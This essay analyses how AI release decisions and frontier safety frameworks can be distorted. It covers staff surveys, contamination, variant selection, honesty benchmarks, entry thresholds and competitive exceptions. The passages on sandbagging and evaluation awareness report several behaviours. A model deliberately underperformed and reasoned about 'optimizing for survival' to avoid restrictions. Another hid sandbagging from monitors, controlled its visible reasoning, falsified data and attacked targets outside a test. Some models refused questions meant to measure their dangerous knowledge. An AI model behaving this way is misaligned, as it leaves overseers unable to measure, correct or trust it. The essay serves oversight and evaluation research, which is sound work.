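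A 50% level is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the developer should act at 5%. Here a false alarm would have meant writing an affirmative case that turned out to be unnecessary, which is surely much less harmful than overlooking a model that can automate AI research. METR recommended adding a survey answer such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

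But more precise percentages would still be opinions. Based on its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR doubts that people judge such effects accurately in surveys. It especially doubts that they can guess the best performance anyone could get from a model they have barely used. On the kernel task, for example, anyone who knew Opus 4.6 only through the standard scaffold had seen less than half of its best performance.

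Sixteen people can also share a blind spot, which weakens a unanimous answer just as a common-cause failure weakens a set of clear tests. If there is a one-in-five chance that all of them would underestimate a model above the threshold, perhaps because they use the same tools, a unanimous no is at most five times as likely for a model below the threshold as for one above it. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was over the threshold should still see a chance of about 5%. That may be low enough for some purposes, but "none of 16" seems to offer much more certainty than that.

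### The wording and the follow-ups

The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", referring to Anthropic's next safety level, ASL-4. It opened with a bold statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level "out or in". METR didn't think mentioning the purpose was inappropriate, but thought the title and opening could nudge employees towards ruling the level out. The label on the key table was more suggestive, because it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated the wording a minor issue.

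Anthropic had good reason to contact at least some of the five. Several had given answers that were hard to reconcile, such as saying that the model could replace a junior researcher but probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But Anthropic reported contacting only people whose answers pointed to danger, so the follow-up could lower the number of such answers but not raise it. If some of the other eleven had also misread the question, or would have changed their minds on reflection, nobody would have found out.

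Mowshowitz suspected something worse, that Anthropic had in effect reminded the five how important it was not to say yes. METR had more information because it received summaries of the follow-ups, though it hadn't seen the conversations. It saw no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It rated this a minor issue as well. It would have been fairer for someone outside the release decision to ask all 16 the same follow-up questions.

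In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR called this inaccurate because one participant hadn't directly answered. It preferred to note that exception and say that the other fifteen, after the follow-ups, thought there was less than a 50% chance that the model met it. METR (2026) published two reviews on 8 May, one of the original report and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Another expected correction concerned the survey question, which had asked what the model could do with modest improvements to its scaffolding. The report left out "modest", which made the staff's negative answers sound slightly stronger than they were.

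### What depended on the finding

The release depended little on the survey. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report, to the standard required above the threshold, for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It wanted to comply with its policy without making difficult judgments near the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, shortly after the model's launch. The opposite survey result might have changed the finding, but the model already had the required security and was about to get its affirmative case. By contrast, OpenAI's exemption of GPT-5.2-Codex delayed the safeguards that go with High.

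This was good design because it made the safeguards much less dependent on the weakest evidence. But Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the approach was "totally against the spirit" of Anthropic's original policy, and that keeping the original commitments would probably have required pausing development. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had failed to honour the spirit of its earlier promises, but he thought releasing Opus 4.6 with the existing safeguards was correct. In the first part of his review, he judged every other company's system to be worse.

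The Risk Report relied more heavily on the survey, using it to support a much broader claim, that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument has three steps. Staff think the model can't replace a junior AI researcher, so it isn't close to fully automating AI research. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model isn't close to automating those either. Without full automation, the risk is low for now.

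METR questioned every step. Besides criticising the survey, it thought the second step was probably right but needed an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing different fields. It also pointed out that AI could make research dangerously fast without entirely eliminating any junior researcher's job. For example, models might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction.

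### Why METR agreed anyway

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any important scientific field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, data on how its staff used the model, and capability trends. METR found this material helpful but not enough without the outside evidence.

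METR's agreement counts in Anthropic's favour, since METR had more information than most critics and was willing to reject the company's reasoning. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic made no redactions. Still, the absence of reports after months of public use can't justify the original decision to release the model. It is also weak evidence about stronger models, because a developer has to decide whether to release them before the public has used them. METR noted that its conclusions didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

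### From replacing a researcher to speeding up research

Mythos Preview did far better on the kernel task than Opus 4.6 had with the standard scaffold. An online summary of its system card, also called *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives Mythos Preview's speed-up as 399×, well above the level that Anthropic had equated with 40 hours of expert work.

In the system cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic turned to measures of speed, namely whether the trend in its models' capabilities is getting steeper and whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. These measures answer METR's objection that research can accelerate a great deal before AI fully automates it. They also replace a guess about what a model could do in three months with an attempt to measure what has happened.

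The disadvantage is that a change in a trend takes time to show. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a capability index normally rises by 15 points a year, that a typical measurement error is 2 points, and that a new model appears every two months. If the pace doubles, the slope across the next three models will be only about 1.8 standard errors above the old one. A fourth model raises that to 2.8, which is fairly convincing, but it appears six months after the first, and by then the index has risen as much as it normally would in a year. METR recommended that Anthropic also track earlier signs, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research.

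Benchmarks can also hide acceleration, because scores have less room to rise as models approach the maximum on the tests behind an index. The trend can then look steady or even slow down while ability grows faster. The automated tests dropped out of the Opus 4.6 decision because of this problem, which could also affect the measure that replaced them.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure the work directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The February figure supports the finding on Opus 4.6, since a model that led almost none of the research was probably not replacing researchers. But the figure reflects only the work staff gave the model, which may be less than it could have done. The increase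 over six months also suggests that a rule-out can go out of date quickly.

The index has a simple relationship to the doubling test. If AI does a share s of the work in no time at all, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

With s at 26%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 50%, it would go twice as fast, and if people did only a tenth of the work, it could go ten times as fast. These figures are rough because work that Claude leads still takes time and supervision, AI also speeds up work that people lead, and a shortage of computing power could slow the whole process. Still, they show why a developer shouldn't wait for the index to approach 100%.

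Anthropic used its own models to produce the index's ratings. These models may misjudge which tasks a model led, and a new model may make the same mistakes as older ones. Anthropic had a related worry in February, when its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software for evaluating that same model. It didn't think this had created a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it.

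For models at the frontier, Anthropic now has several measures to consider, which is an improvement on a survey with one crucial question. These measures are less independent than they look, because the index and the doubling test both try to estimate how much AI contributes to the company's research. How much protection they give also depends on how Anthropic combines them. If it required a clear sign of acceleration in every measure, the decision would again rest on one measure, whichever was slowest to show that sign.

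For other models, the decision can depend on a single comparison. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This approach is reasonable if the assessment of the stronger model was sound, and it avoids repeating the full assessment for every release. But any mistake in that assessment carries over to later models, so it needs the most outside scrutiny.

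Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report again covered automated AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of such reports, but it had not done so for this one when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He urged the Trust to request a review next time.

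## How a test result can be moved by the developer or by the model

Anthropic wrote its own survey, picked the 16 respondents and decided which of them to question again. Any of those choices could have changed the result without any change to the model. Developers make similar choices in every test they run on their own models, and some models can now affect the results too.

### Meeting one condition at a time

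People who know how a test works can change the things it measures. Computer scientists call the study of this *strategic classification*, and most of it concerns a single test. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) found that passing several tests in turn can be easier than passing them all together, because an applicant who has passed a test no longer has to meet its requirements.

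Suppose a job applicant has two interviews. The first interviewer likes caution and dislikes boldness, and passes her if four times her caution minus three times her boldness is at least 1. The second passes anyone whose boldness is at least 1. She starts at zero on both, and the effort of changing is the straight-line distance she moves on a graph of the two qualities. (The numbers come from the paper, but not the qualities.)

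If both interviewers see her together, she needs a caution of 1 and a boldness of 1, which costs her

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

If the interviewers see her one after the other, she can raise her caution to 0.25, just enough to pass the first interview, and then raise her boldness to 1 for the second. These changes total 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. She would then score −2 with the first interviewer, but he has already passed her. The best possible route reduces the total to 1.24.

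A saving of 12% is modest, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the saving has no upper limit. When two tests almost contradict each other, satisfying both at once can take ten or a hundred times as much effort as satisfying them one after the other. But if having more of any quality never hurts an applicant on any test, she does just as well by satisfying all the tests at once.

The interviewers can keep out every unqualified applicant by raising each cut-off by the most an applicant could gain through effort. If she can make at most 1.25 units of effort, the second interviewer should require a boldness of 2.25. The first should require a score of 7.25, because one unit of effort can raise that score by up to five points. Under the paper's assumptions, no other defence that keeps out every unqualified applicant accepts more qualified ones. Separate interviews also accept at least as many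 qualified applicants as a joint one, because qualified applicants, too, need less effort to pass separate interviews. The higher cut-offs do, however, exclude qualified applicants who can't make enough effort to meet them.

An AI developer could follow the applicant's route without noticing. Suppose it wants its model to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. Its engineers train the model until it passes the test for refusing dangerous requests, then make it more helpful until it passes the test for answering harmless ones. Unless they repeat the first test, they may release a version that has never passed both. OpenAI guards against this with Astra by retesting it on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing.

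The analogy is weak in several places. The paper assumes that tests make no mistakes unless somebody games them, and that an applicant's changes never make her better qualified. Real tests are noisy, and extra training may really make a model safer. Dangerous-capability tests also tend to agree, since a less able model is more likely to pass all of them, so there is little to gain from taking them one at a time. The result fits tests of behaviour and safeguards better than it fits dangerous-capability tests.

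The applicant in the paper has to satisfy every interviewer, as under an any-flag rule. Under an all-must-flag rule, a developer that wants an exemption needs only one test not to flag, so it can concentrate on whichever is easiest to influence. The employer in the paper is trying to catch unqualified applicants, whereas an AI developer often writes the test, runs it on its own model and marks the result.

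### Effort goes to what is measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a related problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks and bases pay on those, the employee will spend more time on them and less on the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the test leaves out.

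With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the employer should reward the measured one only if this is positive:

B₁ − s × B₂

B₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured one, and s is the number of hours that each extra measured hour takes away from the unmeasured task. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and s is 0.5, the result is zero, and the employer does best to pay a flat wage. (This assumes that the employee would do some of both tasks anyway. If the measurement is noisy, the best reward is smaller still.)

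Developers have an incentive to get clears under a release rule, because a clear can save months of work on safeguards. A safety team with a month until launch and an honesty score just short of the limit will probably spend the month on that score. The team may learn little about kinds of dishonesty that nobody measures, and the score will improve more than the model's honesty does. This incentive to work on the score grows stronger the more a release depends on one test.

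### Four ways a developer can change a score

A developer can raise a score by training on test material. This problem, called contamination, cast doubt on Astra's perfect ExploitBench result. SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 real software problems, used to be a standard measure of coding ability. An audit OpenAI published in February 2026 found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The two faults can hide each other, because a model that works out a correct solution may fail a problem with faulty checks, while one that remembers the published solution passes.

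The direction of the error matters for a release rule. On a dangerous-capability test, memorised answers make a model look more dangerous, so the developer is likely to be too careful. On a test of honesty or refusals, training on the questions makes the model look safer. OpenAI finished training Astra before it built two tests of whether the model respects restrictions, so those tests avoided this problem.

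Developers also produce many versions of a model and can choose which one to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4. Even if 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average. Similarly, if a developer tests 27 equally dangerous variants and submits the one that looks safest, its danger score will be about two standard errors too low on average.

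A result also depends on how hard the testers try. When GPT-5.3-Codex stopped before solving one of Irregular's hacking exercises, it had often asked for hints or given up, contrary to its instructions. Irregular restarted it and made it continue, according to OpenAI. Suppose a model solves 55% of exercises, gives up on another 20%, and would solve half of those if restarted. Restarts would raise its score from 55% to 65%, which would reverse the result under a 60% cut-off.

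Trying to bring out a model's full ability can conflict with other good testing practices. In one biology test, OpenAI didn't let its Codex models browse the web, because they might have found the answers there. But a real user would have a browser, so the score may understate what the models can help people do.

The wording of the instructions can have a similar effect in behaviour tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. A developer could publish only the second figure, which is accurate, and give a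 very different impression of the model.

Finally, a developer can decide what counts as a flag after it has seen the score. Anthropic's staff survey, for example, had no cut-off until the answers were in. If a model scores 62%, people can usually make a decent argument for a cut-off of either 60% or 65%, but they already know which one allows the release.

### xAI's honesty limit

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, made a score on one public test a condition of release. It introduced numerical limits in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) in August of that year. In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still had the limit on honesty: to be acceptable for deployment, a model had to have a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK.

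*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduced a test to separate honesty from accuracy. The tester first asks the model a neutral question to find out what it treats as true, then pressures it to lie and checks whether it contradicts its earlier answer. A model that is simply mistaken will give the same wrong answer both times, which doesn't count as a lie.

The honesty limit was xAI's only numerical limit for the risk of people losing control of a model. Its limit for biology and chemistry was much stricter, allowing a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. xAI measured this with an internal question set it had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Either limit could decide a release, but the honesty limit was far easier to influence.

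One reason a developer can move a test result is that the questions are public. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains that the company trains the model to be honest and then measures the result on 1,000 MASK questions. Training for honesty is desirable, and there is no evidence that xAI trained on the questions themselves. But an outsider can't tell from the score alone whether the model has become more honest in general or only in situations that resemble the test.

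A short instruction can also change the score. *The MASK Benchmark*, a summary of the MASK research, reports that telling models to "always be honest" improved their honesty by about 12%. If this means percentage points, a model that lied in 56% of cases would then lie in 44%, well under xAI's limit. xAI puts an instruction not to deceive users in its *system prompt*, the text a developer places before every conversation.

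It is reasonable to test a model with the system prompt that users will get, but business customers often write their own, and the model may then be less honest than it was in the test. In a set of workplace tests, OpenAI addressed this problem by reporting results with and without its default policy on when to ask for the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm in 18.8% of runs without the policy and 8.0% with it. For Astra, the figures were 3.4% and 3.0%, so its good behaviour depended much less on the prompt.

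Chance matters too. If a model's true dishonesty rate is 52%, it will get under a limit of 50% on 1,000 questions about one time in ten. A developer that tests five equally dishonest versions will find at least one under the limit about 40% of the time. (This treats each answer as a separate coin toss. If a model gives much the same answers on every run, the true figures are lower.)

The limit was also lenient, because a model could lie in 499 of the 1,000 cases and still meet it. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. This seems mostly right. Lying readily under mild pressure is a bad sign, so the test can give a useful warning. But a model could be honest in these conversations and still act against its developer's wishes when it works on its own for hours, so passing the test is very little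 evidence that a model is safe.

xAI didn't always keep to even this lenient limit. According to the same post, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% in the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, and gave its reasons for accepting that rate.

The limit no longer appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. It doesn't mention MASK and contains no numerical limit for any risk. It refers instead to evaluations, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company, now called SpaceXAI, still seems to use a version of the test, because its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* both have a section on "MASK-Rectified".

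A clear benefit of dropping the limit is that a single weak score no longer decides whether a model is honest enough to release. But outsiders have also lost the only figure they could check for this risk. They could tell that 71.9% was too high only because xAI had published a limit.

### How results drift

All of this can happen in good faith. Public test questions end up in training data because developers collect text from all over the internet. A team submits its best version because that is the one it wants to release. Testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability because they run out of time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them.

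Checking surprising results is another honest, sensible habit that can introduce a bias. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models. When it flags a new model, the surprised engineers look for faults, rerun the test and accept the second result. When it clears the model, they move on. If the second run also has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous model, independently of the first, the test now catches only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of dangerous models. The share it misses rises from 10% to 19%. Anthropic's follow-up questions to staff were one-sided in the same way.

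Outsiders can rarely find out whether a company meant to get a convenient result, though they often argue about it. The score is equally wrong either way, but intent matters more for choosing a remedy. A company can discipline an employee who deliberately submits the lowest of ten scores. When results drift toward the convenient answer without anyone breaking a rule, discipline won't help, and the company needs a procedure that treats welcome and unwelcome results alike, such as repeating every test the same number of times.

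### Refusing, and failing on purpose

A model can also lower its own score without any intent to deceive, by refusing to answer. Developers train models to decline dangerous questions, so a model may refuse the questions meant to measure its dangerous knowledge. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The refusals explained why GPT-5.2 Thinking appeared to know less than the other models.

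When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it therefore counts refusals as successes. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 50 of the other 70 correctly. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures, 71% if the testers leave them out, and 80% if refusals count as successes. The last figure assumes that the model knew the answer every time it refused. That is probably too high, but refusals can then never make a dangerous model look safe. (In a safeguard test, the same refusal is a good result.)

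This precaution doesn't work if the model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called *sandbagging*. Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex and found that it sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, in some cases even though nobody had given it a goal that a low score would serve. Apollo also documented cases where the model reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding deployment restrictions.

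Apollo found low rates of covert deception overall, similar to those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's report gives no figure for how often the model sandbagged. Sandbagging couldn't have changed the finding in biology, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High.

Low scores mattered more in AI self-improvement, where OpenAI ruled out High capability because of GPT-5.3-Codex's results on two tests. The model did about as well as its predecessors on one test and slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on the other, a set of 20 real problems that had held up OpenAI's own research. Nothing in Apollo's findings indicates that the model sandbagged on these tests, but a model trying to avoid restrictions would have produced the same kind of evidence for ruling out High capability.

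By September, the question was whether anyone would notice Astra sandbagging. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's monitors could miss it, and added in the system card that even monitors designed specifically to catch sandbagging could miss it.

OpenAI had instructed Astra to do this, so the result shows an ability rather than an inclination. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. GPT-5.3-Codex showed some inclination to sandbag without instructions, and Astra could hide sandbagging when told to. Because these findings come from different models, they don't establish that either model would do both.

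Sandbagging is hard to detect because a deliberate failure can look exactly like an unintentional one. The best evidence is often the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, but models are gaining more control over this text. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

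OpenAI found no sign that Astra can use unrelated text to hide reasoning that a task requires. The company therefore thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra can do many more such tasks than earlier models could.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. xAI acknowledged in its December framework that a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, intentionally or not.

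Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate rose to 50.6%. Apollo also found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, which looked like a dramatic improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo believed that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests and because there had been so little time.

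More realistic tests help. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions and simulated what each model would have done next. Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these simulations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. The rate in the original sessions, which were real work, was 0.76%, so models sometimes show these signs even when they aren't being tested.

In this simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra received 34, which is 53% fewer. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might, especially as Astra tends to write down less of its reasoning.

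Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI points out that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes nothing around it is real. This complicated the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, in which Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But a model that attacks only what it believes is fake could still do damage by misjudging a real target. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

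OpenAI suggests that if a model reasons during a test about how people will grade or monitor it, the test should be treated much like a contaminated one. The comparison is good, but evaluation awareness can be worse because it could distort several tests at once (a common-cause failure). Contamination usually affects particular questions, while a model that can recognise one test can often recognise others built the same way.

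Suppose each behaviour test catches 90% of unsafe models that don't recognise it but only 10% of those that do, and that an unsafe model has a 40% chance of recognising each test, close to the rate at which Astra mentioned being tested. In the first column below, the model recognises each test independently of the others. In the second, it recognises either all the tests or none.

| Rule | Misses if each test is separate | Misses if the model recognises all or none |
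|---|---|---|
| Any-flag, 3 tests | 7.4% | 29.2% |
| Any-flag, 10 tests | 0.02% | 13.9% |
| All-must-flag, 3 tests | 80.5% | 56.2% |

Ten tests under an any-flag rule would almost never miss an unsafe model with separate recognition, but would miss about one in seven with shared recognition. Adding tests still helps a little in this example, because even a model that recognises a test gets caught 10% of the time.

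The all-must-flag rule does badly in both columns and is also especially vulnerable to sandbagging. A dangerous model would have to underperform on only one test to avoid being flagged, whereas under an any-flag rule it would have to underperform on every test that would otherwise flag it, which gives the testers several chances to notice.

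## Entry conditions, exceptions and final approval

Most release rules have an entry condition that determines which models get the full tests. Some also have exceptions, and people make the final decision. Any of these can decide the outcome, just as a test can. Better tests can't catch a dangerous model that nobody tests, or stop a company from releasing one that the tests have flagged.

### Which models get the full tests

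The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses computation as an entry condition. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are mostly the model's weights. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Another two trillion tokens would put it over.

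The Act provides ways to correct the presumption when it wrongly includes or excludes a model. A developer whose model is over the limit must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

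These remedies probably don't work equally well, because a developer over the limit has a strong reason to point out a mistake and a developer below it has none. The Commission or its experts therefore have to notice a model below the limit themselves.

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations could miss a capable model for several reasons. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. A small model trained on a larger model's answers can also acquire much of its ability with far less computation. The total also covers only work done before release, so it leaves out the computation a model later uses to reason at length or make repeated attempts. All of this can happen without any intent to avoid the rules, but a developer that does want to avoid them can stop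 training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Benchmark scores can also serve as an entry condition. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that developers behind the frontier can adapt. A developer using it runs cheap benchmarks first and postpones the full dangerous-capability tests as long as its model scores below every listed threshold and has no special training on chemical or biological data. This is an any-flag rule, because one high score is enough to trigger the full tests.

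The template leaves the scores blank, so the developer's choice of scores determines when the full tests start. On one benchmark of laboratory protocols, METR gives reference scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It recommends a limit well below both. A developer that chose 50% would start the full tests before its model matched GPT-4o, but one that chose 75% could postpone them until its model nearly matched the experts.

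GPT-4o's 57.4% on the benchmark is a consensus score from 32 answers per question, which will often be higher than a score from single answers. The template permits consensus scoring but doesn't require it, so a developer could use GPT-4o's score as its reference but test its own model with single answers. It might then start the full tests too late.

METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities. A model trained specifically for hacking might score poorly on general knowledge and mathematics, so only the hacking benchmark could flag it. If that benchmark covers only finding flaws in code, a model good at breaking into networks might never get the full tests.

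After the first full evaluation, the template requires another every six months, or sooner if a new model uses at least four times as much "effective compute", a measure that also accounts for better training methods. A developer could therefore release a model with three times as much effective compute two months after an evaluation without repeating it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a broader entry condition. It covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally, major new agents, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. Incremental updates and smaller models derived from larger ones are covered only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But OpenAI may need to test a model to find out whether its capabilities have increased unexpectedly. Its Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

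A second entry condition applies after the automated tests. If a model stays below all the indicative thresholds, the advisory group can recommend taking no further action, and the "deep dives", which may include work by human experts, are then not required. A model that underperforms on the automated tests might therefore never be set to work on a real browser or operating system, as Astra was by OpenAI's experts.

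### Exceptions for competition

OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

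OpenAI's reason is that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. This makes sense when an attacker can choose between two equally capable models, because he will use the less protected one. Strong safeguards on the other model then inconvenience honest users without stopping him. They also cost money. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, which a less careful competitor would avoid.

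The weakness is that the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of 100 attempts at misuse and a competitor's stop 80. OpenAI could let its own fall to 81 and still be more protective, but 19 attempts would succeed instead of one. The condition on overall risk should prevent this unless the competitor's model is an equally good substitute, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. If five companies make this judgment separately, each may correctly find that its own change adds little risk, even though the five changes together add a lot.

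In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. They raised the concern that this could allow standards to weaken across the industry over time.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't use the formal exception. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. Under the framework, the exception's three conditions don't apply to this step. OpenAI could therefore decide that weaker safeguards are "sufficient" partly because of a competitor's release, without announcing an adjustment.

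Such wording may matter legally. Under a California law known as SB-53, Stelling and colleagues explain, large developers must publish their frameworks and can face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. But a company that relies on an exception in its framework has a better defence than one that simply breaks a promise. (OpenAI published a separate governance framework for its duties under Californian and European law in May 2026. OpenAI said then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.)

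On 27 October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the definition of Critical from the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, more than two months after the first report of a rewrite. The April 2025 version said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra had already reached it.

The same version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet "a Critical standard". It gives examples of safeguards only for the High standard, so OpenAI decides what the Critical standard is and when its safeguards meet it. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI released Terra, a cheaper model that also met the Critical threshold, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users with the protections it had built for Astra.

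### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the commitment in earlier versions to pause development if the company's safeguards were not adequate for its models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft of the new policy, told Time that he liked its emphasis on public risk reports. But he worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

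A commitment to pause only when the company has a significant lead *and* the danger is serious has the same structure as an all-must-flag rule. Even alarming test results can't trigger the pause if the company has no significant lead. Suppose Anthropic has a significant lead 20% of the time, and its tests catch 90% of serious dangers. If the two are independent, the commitment would require a pause in only 18% of the cases where a serious danger exists. Better tests could raise that to 20% at most.

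In November, the condition about a lead might well have failed. Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied on Epoch's index of general AI capability. If neither company has a lead, the same commitment would not require either to stop, even if both would prefer to stop together.

A company can still pause when its policy doesn't require it to, and Anthropic did pause general release of new frontier models that autumn. But without a requirement, competitors, governments and the company's own staff can no longer count on a pause when safeguards fall short.

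Before version 3, Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They recognise that a change may be a legitimate adaptation, but outsiders can't easily tell this from weakening unless the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them. Even a published list can be unclear. OpenAI wrote in its change log that its 2025 revision would "clarify our focus on marginal risk". Readers would be unlikely to guess from this that the revision included a provision that can reduce the required safeguards.

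### Who makes the final decision

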